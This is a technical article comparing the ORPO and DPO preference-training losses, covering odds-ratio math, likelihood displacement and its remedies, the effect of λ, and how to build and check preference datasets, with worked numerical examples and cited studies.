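Hong and colleagues consider this important because ORPO trains a model that has not yet had SFT. They argue that a loss that requires a large gap would suppress the rejected answer's tokens too strongly, and many of those tokens are ordinary words that the model still needs. In support, they drew 50,000 pairs of random numbers between 0 and 1, treated them as probabilities, and plotted the log odds ratio and the log probability ratio. Following earlier methods, they multiplied the log probability ratio by a β of 1.0 or 0.2. The log odds ratio had the widest spread. For such numbers, its standard deviation is 2.57, compared with 1.41 for the log probability ratio at a β of 1.0 and 0.28 at 0.2.

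The sampling argument is weak because it mostly shows a difference in scale. Multiplying the log probability ratio by 1.8 would give it the same spread as the log odds ratio. Random numbers are also a poor stand-in for preference pairs, whose two answers respond to the same prompt and often have similar values of P. Finally, a β of 0.2 suits methods such as DPO that add up log-ratios over a whole answer. Applying it to a per-token average makes the plain ratio look much narrower than it is in those methods.

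Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024), in *RainbowPO*, put the relationship more exactly. They proved that when the chosen answer has the higher P,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{OR}}\le-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{1-P_l}\,\log\frac{P_w}{P_l}\right)$$

and that the two sides are nearly equal when P_w and P_l are close. The right-hand side is a length-normalised DPO loss with no reference model, and 1/(1 − P_l) takes the place of β. Using odds is therefore much like using the plain ratio with a β that adjusts itself to each pair. It is 1.25 when the rejected answer's P is 0.2 and 2.56 when it is 0.61. Those values are low for a per-token score. When Zhao and colleagues tuned DPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they settled on a β of 0.01 for the ordinary version and 10 for a length-normalised one.

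Hong and colleagues also trained on UltraFeedback with each ratio, keeping the other settings the same. With the probability ratio, the rejected answers' mean log-probability quickly fell below −4, which corresponds to a P of about 0.02. With the odds ratio, it fell that far only after the model had begun to overfit. This fits their prediction, but they reported only log-probabilities for this comparison, with no win rates or sample answers to show that the odds-ratio model was better. Using the same settings was also not a fair test, because the two ratios are on different scales and a larger β might have made the probability-ratio version lower the rejected answers' probabilities less.

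Judging by the gradients, the effect seems real but modest. With the chosen answer at 0.4 and the rejected one at 0.2, the plain ratio pushes the chosen answer up and the rejected one down with equal strength, 0.33. The odds version pushes the rejected answer down about as hard, at 0.34, but pushes the chosen one up harder, at 0.45. Once the rejected answer has fallen to 0.05, its downward push is 0.08 with odds and 0.11 with the plain ratio, so the odds version does ease off sooner, but by less than a third in this example. Gorbatovski and colleagues, who tuned both kinds of method more thoroughly, found that the choice between odds and DPO's reference-based ratio was secondary.

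### Why the odds need length normalisation

If ORPO used the total probability of an answer, using odds instead of probabilities would make no practical difference. The policy's total probabilities for the two wine-stain answers are about 0.000000006 and 0.00000004. For both, 1 minus the probability is so close to 1 that dividing by it changes almost nothing. The log probability ratio is −2, and the log odds ratio is −2.00000004. The two ratios would be even closer for longer answers.

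Averaging log-probabilities over tokens makes P large enough that 1 − P differs noticeably from 1. For the same two answers, 1 − P is 0.72 and 0.79. A program that sums the log-probabilities instead will still run and report a falling loss, but it will train on a plain probability ratio, with the bias towards short answers that comes from using totals.

The survey *LLM Post-Training* (Kumar, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025) misstates ORPO's odds ratio as the policy's probability of the preferred answer divided by its probability of the rejected one. This formula omits the odds, the length normalisation and the SFT term. On the wine-stain pair, it gives a loss of 2.13 instead of the correct L_OR of 0.525, and it treats the pair as wrongly ranked because the rejected answer is shorter. Implementers can check the loss against the original ORPO paper, which defines it correctly but prints an incorrect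 gradient.

### The SFT loss inside the odds-ratio term

Expanding L_OR gives three terms:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{OR}}=-\log P_w-\log(1-P_l)+\log\big[P_w(1-P_l)+P_l(1-P_w)\big]$$

The first term is the negative log-likelihood of the chosen answer, which is the SFT loss again. The second is an unlikelihood penalty on the rejected answer, and the third depends on the probabilities of both answers. The whole expression can be pictured as two independent coins, one for each answer, that land heads with probabilities P_w and P_l. The square bracket is the probability that exactly one coin lands heads, and L_OR is the negative log of the probability that the chosen answer's coin landed heads, given that exactly one did.

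The full loss therefore weights −log P_w by 1 + λ. Gorbatovski and colleagues, who derived this expansion, concluded that the separate SFT term might be redundant. They proposed running SFT first and then training on L_OR alone, with the log odds ratio multiplied by a factor β.

A model trained in one stage from the base still needs the explicit SFT term to learn to write the chosen answers, because the third term in the algebra cancels much of the first. Suppose both answers become ten times less likely per token, so that P falls from 0.4 and 0.2 to 0.04 and 0.02. The SFT loss on the chosen answer rises by 2.30, but L_OR rises by only 0.08, from 0.32 to 0.40. L_OR depends mainly on the gap between the answers and hardly at all on how likely the chosen one is. After a separate SFT stage, the model can already write answers like the chosen ones, so leaving the term out is more reasonable.

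### What limits drift without a reference model

ORPO has no term that measures how far the model has moved from its starting point. Gorbatovski and colleagues saw the effect of this in their version with β. A high β keeps a DPO model close to the reference model, but the odds-based methods did not start from near-zero divergence even at high β. This is less of a defect when training starts from a base model, because the purpose is to turn a model that continues text into one that answers requests, and keeping it close to a frozen copy of the base model would hinder that.

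The main restraint is the SFT term, which Zhao and colleagues describe as ORPO's regulariser. L_OR alone would let training widen the gap by making both answers less likely, provided the rejected one fell further. The SFT term discourages this because a tenfold drop in the chosen answer's P adds 2.30 to the loss. A large λ weakens this effect. In Hong and colleagues' runs on Mistral-7B, the chosen answers did become less likely when λ was 1.0.

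The penalty also weakens as the rejected answer becomes less likely. When the chosen answer's P is 0.4, the downward push on the rejected answer is 0.34 if its P is 0.2, 0.08 if it is 0.05 and 0.015 if it is 0.01. The unlikelihood method that Rafailov and colleagues tried does not weaken in this way. As with DPO, the learning rate and the number of steps also limit how far the weights can move.

ORPO therefore ties the model to the chosen answers, while DPO ties it to the reference model. If a chosen answer is merely the better of two poor ones, ORPO's SFT term still trains the model to reproduce it, whereas DPO can lower the probability of both. Neither loss constrains the model much beyond the dataset, because both are computed only on the answers in the preference pairs. Even DPO's reference model enters the loss only through its log-probabilities for those answers.

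## What each loss does to the chosen and rejected answers

ORPO trains the policy directly on the chosen answers, while DPO compares the policy with a reference model, so the two losses give very different training signals on the same pair. Suppose the chosen answer has 20 tokens and the rejected answer has 30, and the reference model gives both a mean log-probability of −1.05 per token. Partway through training, the policy gives the chosen answer a mean of −1.0 per token and the rejected answer −1.1.

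### One pair through both losses

| | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 20 | 30 |
| Total log-probability, reference model | −21 | −31.5 |
| Total log-probability, policy | −20 | −33 |
| Log-ratio | +1 | −1.5 |
| P under the policy | 0.368 | 0.333 |
| Odds | 0.582 | 0.499 |

DPO uses the log-ratios, which differ by 2.5. With β at 0.1, the margin between the implicit rewards is 0.25, and the loss is −log σ(0.25) = 0.576. The gradient pushes every chosen token up and every rejected token down with the same weight, βσ(−0.25) = 0.1 × 0.438 = 0.044. The rejected answer is longer, so its total downward push is 1.31, compared with a total upward push of 0.88 on the chosen answer.

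In ORPO, the ratio of the chosen answer's odds to the rejected answer's odds is 1.166. Its logarithm is 0.154, which gives an odds-ratio loss L_OR of 0.619. The SFT loss is 1.0, so with λ at 0.1 the total loss is 1.0 + 0.1 × 0.619 = 1.062. The weight δ on the odds-ratio gradient is 0.462. The chosen answer's log P is pushed up by 1 from the SFT term plus 0.1 × 0.462 / 0.632 = 0.073 from the odds-ratio term, or 0.054 for each of its 20 tokens. The rejected answer's log P is pushed down by 0.1 × 0.462 / 0.667 = 0.069, or 0.002 for each of its 30 tokens.

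The two methods use different learning rates, so 0.044 and 0.054 are not comparable. The ratio of upward to downward push within each loss is more useful to compare. The table also includes larger values of λ and a version of DPO with an extra NLL term, discussed below.

| Loss | Push up per chosen token | Push down per rejected token | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 0.044 | 0.044 | 1 |
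| DPO plus the mean NLL of the chosen answer | 0.094 | 0.044 | 2.1 |
| ORPO, λ = 1.0 | 0.087 | 0.023 | 3.8 |
| ORPO, λ = 0.5 | 0.068 | 0.012 | 5.9 |
| ORPO, λ = 0.1 | 0.054 | 0.002 | 23 |

On this pair too, ORPO at λ = 0.1 is mostly fine-tuning. The SFT term supplies 93% of the push on the chosen answer, and deleting the rejected answer would change the update very little. DPO trains only on the difference between the two answers, so if they were identical, its gradient would be zero, while ORPO would still train the model to reproduce the answer.

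### How DPO's loss can fall while the chosen answer becomes less likely

If training had instead lowered the chosen answer's log-probability from −21 to −24 and the rejected one's from −31.5 to −37, the log-ratios would be −3 and −5.5. They would still differ by 2.5, so the DPO loss would still be 0.576, although the policy would be about 20 times less likely than the reference model to write the chosen answer. ORPO's loss would be 1.267 instead of 1.062, almost entirely because of the SFT term.

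This happens often in real training. The average log-probability of the chosen answers falls along with the loss, which Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) shows an example with Pythia-410M, a small open model, on Anthropic's dialogue data. After training switched from SFT to DPO, the log-probabilities of both the chosen and rejected answers could fall even as the gap between them widened.

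It may seem odd that the chosen answer can fall when the gradient explicitly pushes it up. The reason is that both answers share the same parameters. Write g_w and g_l for the gradients of the two log-probabilities. A small step of gradient descent on one pair changes the chosen answer's log-probability, and the gap between the two, in proportion to

$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_w)\;\propto\;\|g_w\|^2-g_w\cdot g_l,\qquad \Delta\big[\log\pi_\theta(y_w)-\log\pi_\theta(y_l)\big]\;\propto\;\|g_w-g_l\|^2$$

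The second quantity is never negative, so the gap widens and the loss falls. The first is negative whenever the overlap g_w·g_l is larger than ‖g_w‖². The chosen answer then becomes less likely, because the part of the update that lowers the rejected answer's probability also lowers the chosen answer's, by more than the other part raises it. This can happen only if the rejected answer has the larger gradient, which is more likely when it is longer.

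The same calculation for ORPO shows that the last column of the table above also gives the threshold the overlap must pass before ORPO lowers the chosen answer's probability. On that pair, the overlap would have to exceed 23 times ‖g_w‖² at λ = 0.1, and 3.8 times at λ = 1.0. These thresholds hold only for one pair and plain gradient descent, whereas real batches mix many pairs and the usual optimisers rescale the gradient.

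Pal and colleagues had already described the problem in *Smaug* (2024), for pairs that differ by only a few tokens. Suppose the chosen answer is "The total is 42 euros" and the rejected one is "The total is 48 euros". The answers are identical before the number, so their gradients cancel exactly there. After the number, DPO raises the probability of "euros" following "42" and lowers it following "48", though the two contexts are nearly identical. If the model is less sure of "euros" after "48", the downward push has the larger gradient and can make "euros" less likely in the chosen answer too.

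Edit distance turned out to be a poor guide outside such controlled cases. Razin and colleagues proposed a measure based on the model's hidden embeddings, the vectors it computes at each position before predicting the next token. Their centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score adds up these vectors over each answer and compares the sums:

$$\mathrm{CHES}=\Big\langle\sum_k h^{w}_k,\;\sum_{k'} h^{l}_{k'}\Big\rangle-\Big\|\sum_k h^{w}_k\Big\|^2$$

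The CHES score has the same form as the gradient condition with the sign reversed, so a high score predicts that the chosen answer's probability will fall. To test this, a model was trained on each of several subsets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs, taken from five points in the CHES ranking. The higher the subset's score, the further the probability of the chosen answers fell, and on the lowest-scoring subsets it rose. Ranking pairs by edit distance did not produce this pattern. High-scoring pairs often had a longer rejected answer than chosen answer, as the gradient argument would suggest.

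Razin and colleagues saw the chosen answer's probability fall when they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a single example, and again when they trained base models that had not had SFT. The effect therefore doesn't require limited model capacity, multiple training examples or an initial SFT stage, which other researchers had blamed, though more examples can make it worse. It also occurred with IPO, which sets a finite target for the gap between the two log-probabilities but does not fix the level of either.

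The reference model only weakly prevents a large fall in the answers' probabilities. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) shows that the DPO loss also follows from a weaker objective, in which the penalty covers only the answers in the dataset. If t is the policy's probability of an answer divided by the reference model's, the KL penalty on that answer is proportional to t log t, which is lowest at t = 1/e (about 0.37), not t = 1. A policy can lower t for both answers in a pair, although it cannot lower t for every possible answer because the probabilities must sum to one. If some answer outside the data has at least as high a reward as both answers, the best policy for the weaker objective gives each of them at most 37% of its reference probability.

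This result explains why the loss doesn't prevent displacement, but it doesn't show that training must produce it, since the same loss also follows from the full objective. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) recounts a stronger argument, that DPO inevitably makes the chosen answers less likely because the log-ratio, averaged over the reference model's own answers, is minus a KL divergence and so cannot be positive. That is correct for the reference model's answers as a whole, but it applies to the chosen ones only to the extent that they are typical of what that model writes, as they may be after SFT on the same answers. The rises on the low-CHES subsets show that a fall is not inevitable.

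### Where the lost probability goes

If both answers become less likely, others must become more likely. Razin and colleagues looked for these other answers in a simple setting, where each prompt contained a statement and the model had to agree or disagree in one token. They fine-tuned three models on the preferred token and then ran DPO on a single prompt. The table gives some of their results, with the largest fall in probability during training averaged over ten runs.

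| Model | Training preference | Probability of the preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 to 0.03 | "yes" and other spellings of "Yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 to 0.39 | "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 to 0.44 | "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 to 0.01 | "No" after a space, but also "Yes" |

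The first row shows by far the largest fall on Llama, but the fall is harmless because "yes" means the same as "Yes". In the last row, training OLMo to prefer one way of disagreeing over another made it more likely to agree, which the researchers call catastrophic displacement.

This happens because of how a model scores tokens. Each token has a vector, called its unembedding, and its score is the inner product of that vector with the hidden embedding of the prompt. The DPO update moves the hidden embedding towards the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. For "No" and "Never", the subtraction removes most of what the vectors share, including whatever makes both words negative. The resulting vector may point in a direction unrelated to "No", and the update raises the score of any token whose vector points that way. The same principle applies to longer answers, but Razin and colleagues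 could not say in general which answers would become more likely.

Another proposal is that the probability moves to the answer that was already most likely under the model. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* describes this "squeezing effect" as DPO taking probability from every answer except the most confident one. Ren and Sutherland, who identified the effect in 2024, suggested that it also causes displacement. Razin and colleagues disagree. They proved that the chosen answer's probability never falls in the simplified model behind that analysis, where the prompt's hidden embedding stays fixed, because the upward push on the chosen answer always offsets the squeezing. Squeezing may still describe where some of the probability ends up, and *Gradient-Gated DPO* reports it on Pythia-410M alongside a fall in the probability of both answers.

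In a realistic safety experiment, Razin and colleagues used DPO to try to make Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse more unsafe requests. Both models already refused most of them. The researchers sampled two answers to each prompt from each model, marked refusals as better than non-refusals, and used a reward model to break ties. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts instead fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, with similar drops on held-out prompts.

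For more than 70% of the prompts, both sampled answers were refusals. Much of the DPO training therefore taught the models to prefer one refusal to another, and they began to comply with the prompts instead. Training only on pairs of non-refusals caused the same problem. The usual trade-off between safety and helpfulness can't explain the result, because nothing in the data rewarded helpfulness. The models were small by current standards, and Razin and colleagues don't claim that such failures are universal. They point out that DPO has often worked well for general instruction following, where displacement may be mostly harmless.

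### Remedies, including DPO with an NLL term

The simplest change to the loss is to add the NLL of the chosen answer:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}+\alpha\,\big(-\log P_w\big)$$

where α sets the weight of the new term. In the worked example with α at 1, the loss rises from 1.576 to 1.776 when the chosen answer falls from −20 to −24 and the rejected one from −33 to −37, while plain DPO gives the same loss for both. The addition leaves the push on the rejected answer unchanged and roughly doubles the push on the chosen one. Some implementations use the total log-probability instead of the mean. On this pair that would make the new term 20 times as strong, so a value of α means little without knowing which version it belongs to.

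This modification brings DPO close to ORPO. Contrastive preference optimisation (CPO), developed for machine translation, makes the same change and also drops the reference model, as *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* (2024) explains. This leaves an SFT loss plus a contrast between the two answers' log-probabilities. ORPO has the same two parts but computes the contrast from odds and per-token averages.

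There is good evidence that the NLL term keeps the chosen answers from becoming less likely. In the refusal experiment, adding it to DPO prevented the drop in refusal rates. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) used a length-normalised DPO loss with a similar term and found that the chosen answers' implicit reward stayed roughly flat. It had no run without the term, so we can't tell how far the reward would have fallen otherwise.

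On the refusal task, Razin and colleagues raised refusal rates more by filtering the data than by adding the NLL term. They kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but refusal rates dropped again beyond that. Training on a separate set of human-labelled answers from a variety of models also avoided the problem. Discarding at least 85% of a dataset is a serious drawback, and it is an open question whether filtering would help general chat training. It is probably best to avoid pairs whose answers do the same thing, such as two refusals.

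Pairs are most useful when the two answers differ mainly in what the model should learn, not when they look as different as possible. *DCRM* (Huang and Goyal, 2025) trained three small chat models with DPO on differently built datasets and compared their gains on AlpacaEval 2. Models gained more from pairs with a smaller edit distance (a correlation of −0.51) and from pairs with a larger difference in reward (0.43). The best single predictor (0.59) was the difference in reward divided by the distance between the answers. This is compatible with the refusal results, because two refusals are close together but hardly differ in quality, so they would probably score low on this measure too.

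Pal and colleagues' own remedy, DPO-Positive, adds a penalty inside the logistic function:

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\Big[h-\mu\max\!\Big(0,\;\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}\Big)\Big]\right)$$

Here h is the difference between the two log-ratios, as before, and μ is the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero as long as the chosen answer is at least as likely as it was under the reference model. In the example where both answers fell, the chosen answer's log-probability is 3 below its reference value. With μ at 5, this raises the loss from 0.576 to 1.50, so training pushes strongly to make the chosen answer more likely again. Unlike an NLL term, the penalty stops pushing once the chosen answer is back at its reference level.

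The *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a released model trained with DPO-Positive because plain DPO can make preferred answers less likely when the two answers barely differ. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) argues that DPO-Positive's penalty becomes substantial only when the chosen answer's probability approaches zero, and reports that the rejected answers still dominate training and can raise the probability of unrelated text. The first objection seems overstated for answers of normal length, whose total probability is always close to zero. The penalty depends on how far the chosen answer has fallen relative to the reference model, and in the example it more than doubles the loss after a fall of only 0.15 per token. The second objection is more serious, because supporting the chosen answer does not determine where the probability taken from the rejected answer goes.

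Pipano and colleagues instead replaced the KL penalty with one that is lowest when the policy matches the reference model. The resulting loss, SquaredPO, divides β by each answer's probability ratio, so the coefficient on a chosen answer grows as the answer becomes less likely. When they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Reddit summaries for four epochs, SquaredPO reduced displacement and performed competitively with DPO. Summaries are short, but over an answer of several hundred tokens, the ratio can easily change by a factor of billions. The coefficient would change by the same factor, which could make training unstable.

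Preventing displacement does not necessarily improve the model. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* cites a 2026 comparison by Li in which none of 20 DPO variants beat the original DPO after correcting for multiple testing. An NLL term is therefore best seen as protection for tasks where displacement does damage, rather than as a general upgrade.

### When implicit reward and likelihood disagree

On the wine-stain pair, DPO counted the ranking as correct although the rejected answer had the higher total log-probability. It can also do so when the rejected answer has the higher mean log-probability per token. If the reference model in the worked example started at −1.3 per token for the chosen answer and −1.0 for the rejected one, and the policy had reached −1.25 and −1.05, the log-ratios would still be +1 and −1.5, and the DPO loss would still be 0.576. But the rejected answer would have the higher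 mean log-probability, and ORPO's log odds ratio would be −0.29, meaning that the pair is wrongly ranked under ORPO.

DPO's implicit reward often ranks a pair correctly even when the model gives the rejected answer a higher mean log-probability than the chosen one. Meng and colleagues checked a DPO model on the UltraFeedback pairs it had trained on and found this in almost half of the pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly. They consider this a flaw in DPO, because the implicit reward depends on the reference model, which plays no part when the trained model writes an answer. They designed SimPO to avoid it.

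The finding is a good reason not to treat DPO's reward accuracy, the share of pairs in which the chosen answer has the higher implicit reward, as the share of prompts on which the model would write the better answer. It is weaker evidence that DPO has failed. A model rarely produces either answer from the dataset, especially if other models wrote them, so it can learn to be more helpful from a pair without reversing its ranking of those two texts. The DPO model that Meng and colleagues tested still beat its SFT starting point on all three of their chat tests.

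This mismatch is a separate problem from displacement. In Razin and colleagues' experiments, the chosen answer often stayed more likely than the rejected one even as both became less likely. In the modified example, the chosen answer has become more likely but is still less likely than the rejected one. ORPO's odds-ratio term acts directly on the order of the mean log-probabilities, but it has little influence at λ = 0.1, so ORPO does not guarantee the right order either.

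### What λ changes in ORPO

Razin and colleagues left the analysis of ORPO to future work. The best direct evidence on ORPO comes from Hong and colleagues, who trained Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback with three values of λ and tracked the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers.

| λ | Chosen answers | Rejected answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Rose | Did not fall | Stayed small |
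| 0.5 | Rose | Fell | Widened |
| 1.0 | Fell | Fell further | Widened |

The first row matches the worked pair, where the push on a rejected token at λ = 0.1 was almost zero. In the last row, ORPO shows the same pattern as DPO, even though its loss still includes the SFT term. The worked pair does not predict this, because its upward push per token is still 3.8 times the downward one. The difference probably comes from the combined effect of many pairs, and may also come from rejected answers with a higher P than the one in the worked pair.

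A λ of 1.0 does not always have this effect. Hong and colleagues also used it in the OPT-350M run, where the probability of the chosen answers did not fall. The two runs differ in both model and data, so we can't tell which was responsible. One plausible reason is that the small model had more to learn from the chosen answers, so the SFT term would have raised their probability more strongly and consistently.

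Hong and colleagues also compared λ = 0.1 and λ = 1.0 on MT-Bench. The model with the larger λ did worse in extraction, mathematics and reasoning, where questions usually have one right answer, and better in STEM, humanities and roleplay, where many answers are acceptable. They suggest that a large λ adapts the model too closely to the chosen answers in the training set. But they also found that those answers became less likely at λ = 1.0, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. Likelihood displacement explains the pattern better, because moving probability away from a reference answer does little harm in roleplay and a lot in arithmetic. However, MT-Bench has only about ten questions per category, and Hong and colleagues tested only one model at each setting, so the pattern is suggestive at most. They say that the best λ depends on the model and its intended use.

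### When a falling chosen probability is harmful

For open-ended requests, a fall in the chosen answer's probability is often harmless. If a 300-token answer loses 30 in total log-probability, each token has become only about 10% less probable on average, and the lost probability may have moved to other wordings of the same advice. A fall can even be desirable when both answers in the pair are poor.

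Lowering the probability of the chosen answer is most dangerous when few answers are acceptable, because the lost probability will mostly go to wrong ones. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) gives this as the likely reason that DPO tended to reduce performance in mathematics and reasoning in four studies from 2024 and 2025. The same should apply to extracting a figure from a document or producing output in a strict format. A wide margin between the chosen and rejected answers does not rule out the problem. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* cites an experiment by Pollanen (2026) with a LLaMA model on logic tasks, in which larger margins went with worse reasoning as β varied (correlation −0.91).

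Safety training is a less obvious case, because there are many acceptable ways to refuse. The harm comes from pairs of similar refusals, which can shift probability from refusing to complying. A fall in the chosen answers' probability is also a bad sign when they are expert demonstrations that the model is supposed to imitate. An NLL term or a small λ is a sensible precaution in all these cases. The log-probability curve doesn't show whether a fall is harmful, so anyone who sees one during training needs to read the model's outputs or score them on a task with known answers.

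## Preparing the preference data

DPO and ORPO use the same file format. Each record holds a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer, and in a multi-turn conversation the prompt includes every earlier turn. Hong and colleagues removed records in which the two answers were identical or either one was empty. Under DPO, the model learns nothing from identical answers. An empty answer has no tokens to average over, which leaves ORPO's P undefined. If the software appends an end-of-answer token, P is defined, but an empty chosen answer trains the model to stop immediately.

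The same file can still suit one method better than the other. ORPO's SFT term trains the model to reproduce the chosen answers, so those answers have to be good. DPO depends on the contrast between the two answers relative to the reference model, so even a mediocre chosen answer is useful if the rejected one is worse. The contrast is most informative when both answers resemble what the reference model writes. If they don't, much of the training changes the probability of text the model would rarely produce.

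On-policy pairs meet this condition because their answers come from the model about to be trained. ORPO can use them too if it starts from an instruction-tuned model. A base model's samples are often not answers, so one-stage ORPO needs off-policy answers written by people or other models.

### A recipe for on-policy pairs

Meng and colleagues made on-policy pairs for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. The first four steps below follow their recipe, and the last two are checks that any preference dataset needs.

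1. Collect prompts that cover the intended uses. Meng and colleagues took theirs from UltraFeedback, which has about 60,000.
2. Sample several answers to each prompt. They sampled five at a temperature of 0.8, or about 300,000 answers in all. At temperature 0 the five would be identical, and at a very high temperature many would be incoherent.
3. Score the answers. They used PairRM, an open ranking model.
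4. Make the highest-scoring answer the chosen one and the lowest-scoring answer the rejected one. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of five answers is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, against 0.56 for the better of two. Skip prompts where the scores tie or both answers do the same thing, such as refuse.
5. Compare the lengths of the chosen and rejected answers.
6. Hold out a test set, splitting by prompt so that no prompt appears on both sides.

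They did this once, before training, and did not sample again from the improved model.

The length check counts how often the chosen answer is the longer one. If that is much more than half the time, the model partly learns from the labels to write longer answers. DPO is prone to this because its loss sums log-probabilities over tokens. On held-out answers, Meng and colleagues found a correlation of 0.59 between length and mean log-probability in a DPO model, compared with 0.34 for SimPO, which divides by length. However, the DPO model's own answers were no longer than SimPO's, so the correlation suggests a risk of longer answers but doesn't prove it. ORPO also divides by length, but its SFT term still trains the model to copy the length of the chosen answers.

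With five candidates per prompt, you can often pick two of similar length. Another option is R-DPO, a version of DPO that trains less strongly on pairs whose chosen answer is longer. In Meng and colleagues' four set-ups, its length-controlled win rate was between 0.6 points lower and 2.3 points higher than DPO's, so it is worth trying only if the length check shows a problem.

The test set should supply prompts for the model to answer as well as pairs for it to rank, because ranking accuracy can improve while the answers get worse. As Meng and colleagues raised SimPO's target margin, the share of held-out pairs ranked correctly kept rising, but the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose and then fell.

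The choice of ranking model made a large difference to both losses. Meng and colleagues later replaced PairRM with ArmoRM, a stronger reward model, for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. DPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 40.3% to 48.2%, and ORPO's rose from 28.5% to 38.1%. The starting model scored 26.0%, so ORPO had gained only 2.5 points with the PairRM labels. Both losses started from the instruction-tuned model, so the result may not apply to one-stage ORPO. Meng and colleagues also changed SimPO's settings for the new labels. If they retuned DPO and ORPO as well, the labels don't explain the whole gain.

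### The quality of the chosen answers

In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) varied the chosen and rejected answers one at a time. They started from Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT, an open model with no preference training, and used 41,633 prompts from UltraFeedback and 4,603 from Open Assistant 2, a public set of conversations. A 27-billion-parameter reward model scored the available answers, and the researchers kept five per prompt, graded from best to worst. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 after DPO, averaged over three runs. The starting model scored 12.7%.

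| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Open Assistant 2 | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Worst | 15.2% | 25.8% |
| Medium | Worst | 17.0% | 26.7% |
| High | Worst | 17.4% | 30.9% |
| Best | Worst | 20.9% | 36.5% |
| Best | Low | 19.2% | 34.5% |
| Best | Medium | 19.3% | 34.2% |
| Best | High | 19.6% | 33.6% |

On UltraFeedback, improving the chosen answer from low to best added 10.7 points, while worsening the rejected answer from high to worst added only 2.9. Pan and colleagues overstate their results when they write that every benchmark improved steadily as the chosen answers got better. On UltraFeedback, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, dipped from 79.3% to 78.6% before reaching 80.4%. With every Open Assistant 2 mixture, the model scored lower on IFEval after DPO than before.

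In the first four rows, the gap between the two answers widens as the chosen one improves, so either change could explain the gain. Pan and colleagues separated the two effects in a second experiment. When they held the average gap roughly constant, better chosen answers added 7.1 points in one comparison and 8.7 in another. Widening the gap by changing only the rejected answers added 0.8 and 1.4 points, gains too small to rely on.

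They also offer a theoretical explanation. Write π_w for the distribution that the chosen answers come from and π_l for that of the rejected ones. If the two answers in each pair are independent draws, the policy that minimises the DPO loss is

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Pan and colleagues conclude that the chosen answers limit how good the model can become, but the formula doesn't imply a strict limit when β is small. Suppose a prompt has one good and one poor answer, and the reference model writes each half the time. The good answer makes up 60% of the chosen answers and 50% of the rejected ones. SFT on the chosen answers would bring the model to 60%. The DPO optimum at β = 0.1 is 98%, because the formula raises the ratio of each answer's chosen share to its rejected share to the tenth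 power. Real training stops well short of the optimum, but the example shows how DPO can produce a model better than its chosen answers. ORPO's SFT term keeps pulling the model towards 60%.

Pan and colleagues tested only DPO. Their main finding should carry over to ORPO, probably more strongly, because ORPO imitates the chosen answers directly. The quality of the rejected answers should matter even less at λ = 0.1, where they have almost no effect on the model. Hong and colleagues offer little evidence on this. They trained Mistral-7B with ORPO on the original UltraFeedback and on a cleaned version of about the same size. With the cleaned version, the raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 11.33% to 12.20%, which is within the margin of error, and IFEval accuracy rose from 61.6% to 66.2%.

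### Where the answers come from

Huang and Goyal compared answers from different sources, again using only DPO. They kept the UltraFeedback prompts and used ArmoRM to choose the better answer, except in the last row of the table, where Gemma's answer always counted as chosen. The figures are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval, judged by GPT-4o-mini.

| Source of the two answers | LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | LLaMA-3.2-1B-Instruct |
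|---|---|---|
| No DPO training | 12.6% | 14.2% |
| The model itself | 22.4% | 22.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | 15.9% | 24.6% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 15.5% | 19.4% |
| One from Gemma, one from Mistral | 14.1% | 20.0% |
| The same pairs, Gemma always chosen | 13.3% | 10.3% |

For LLaMA-2, the model's own answers were clearly the best source. For the smaller LLaMA-3.2, Gemma's answers did slightly better, so on-policy pairs are a good default but not a requirement. Huang and Goyal sampled five answers per prompt for the single-source sets but only one from each model for the mixed pairs, which put the mixed pairs at a disadvantage.

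A dataset may not need many on-policy answers. Pan and colleagues added the model's own samples to off-policy UltraFeedback data as rejected answers. When the chosen answers were good, a 10% share of these samples raised the length-controlled win rate from 34.5% to 39.4%, and a 20% share did no better. When the chosen answers were poor, the 10% share raised the win rate only from 25.8% to 27.7%.

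Huang and Goyal also used their ratio of reward difference to distance, the distance-calibrated reward margin (DCRM), to choose pairs from an existing pool. In full, it is

$$\mathrm{DCRM}=\frac{\sigma(r_w-r_l)-0.5}{e+p+1}$$

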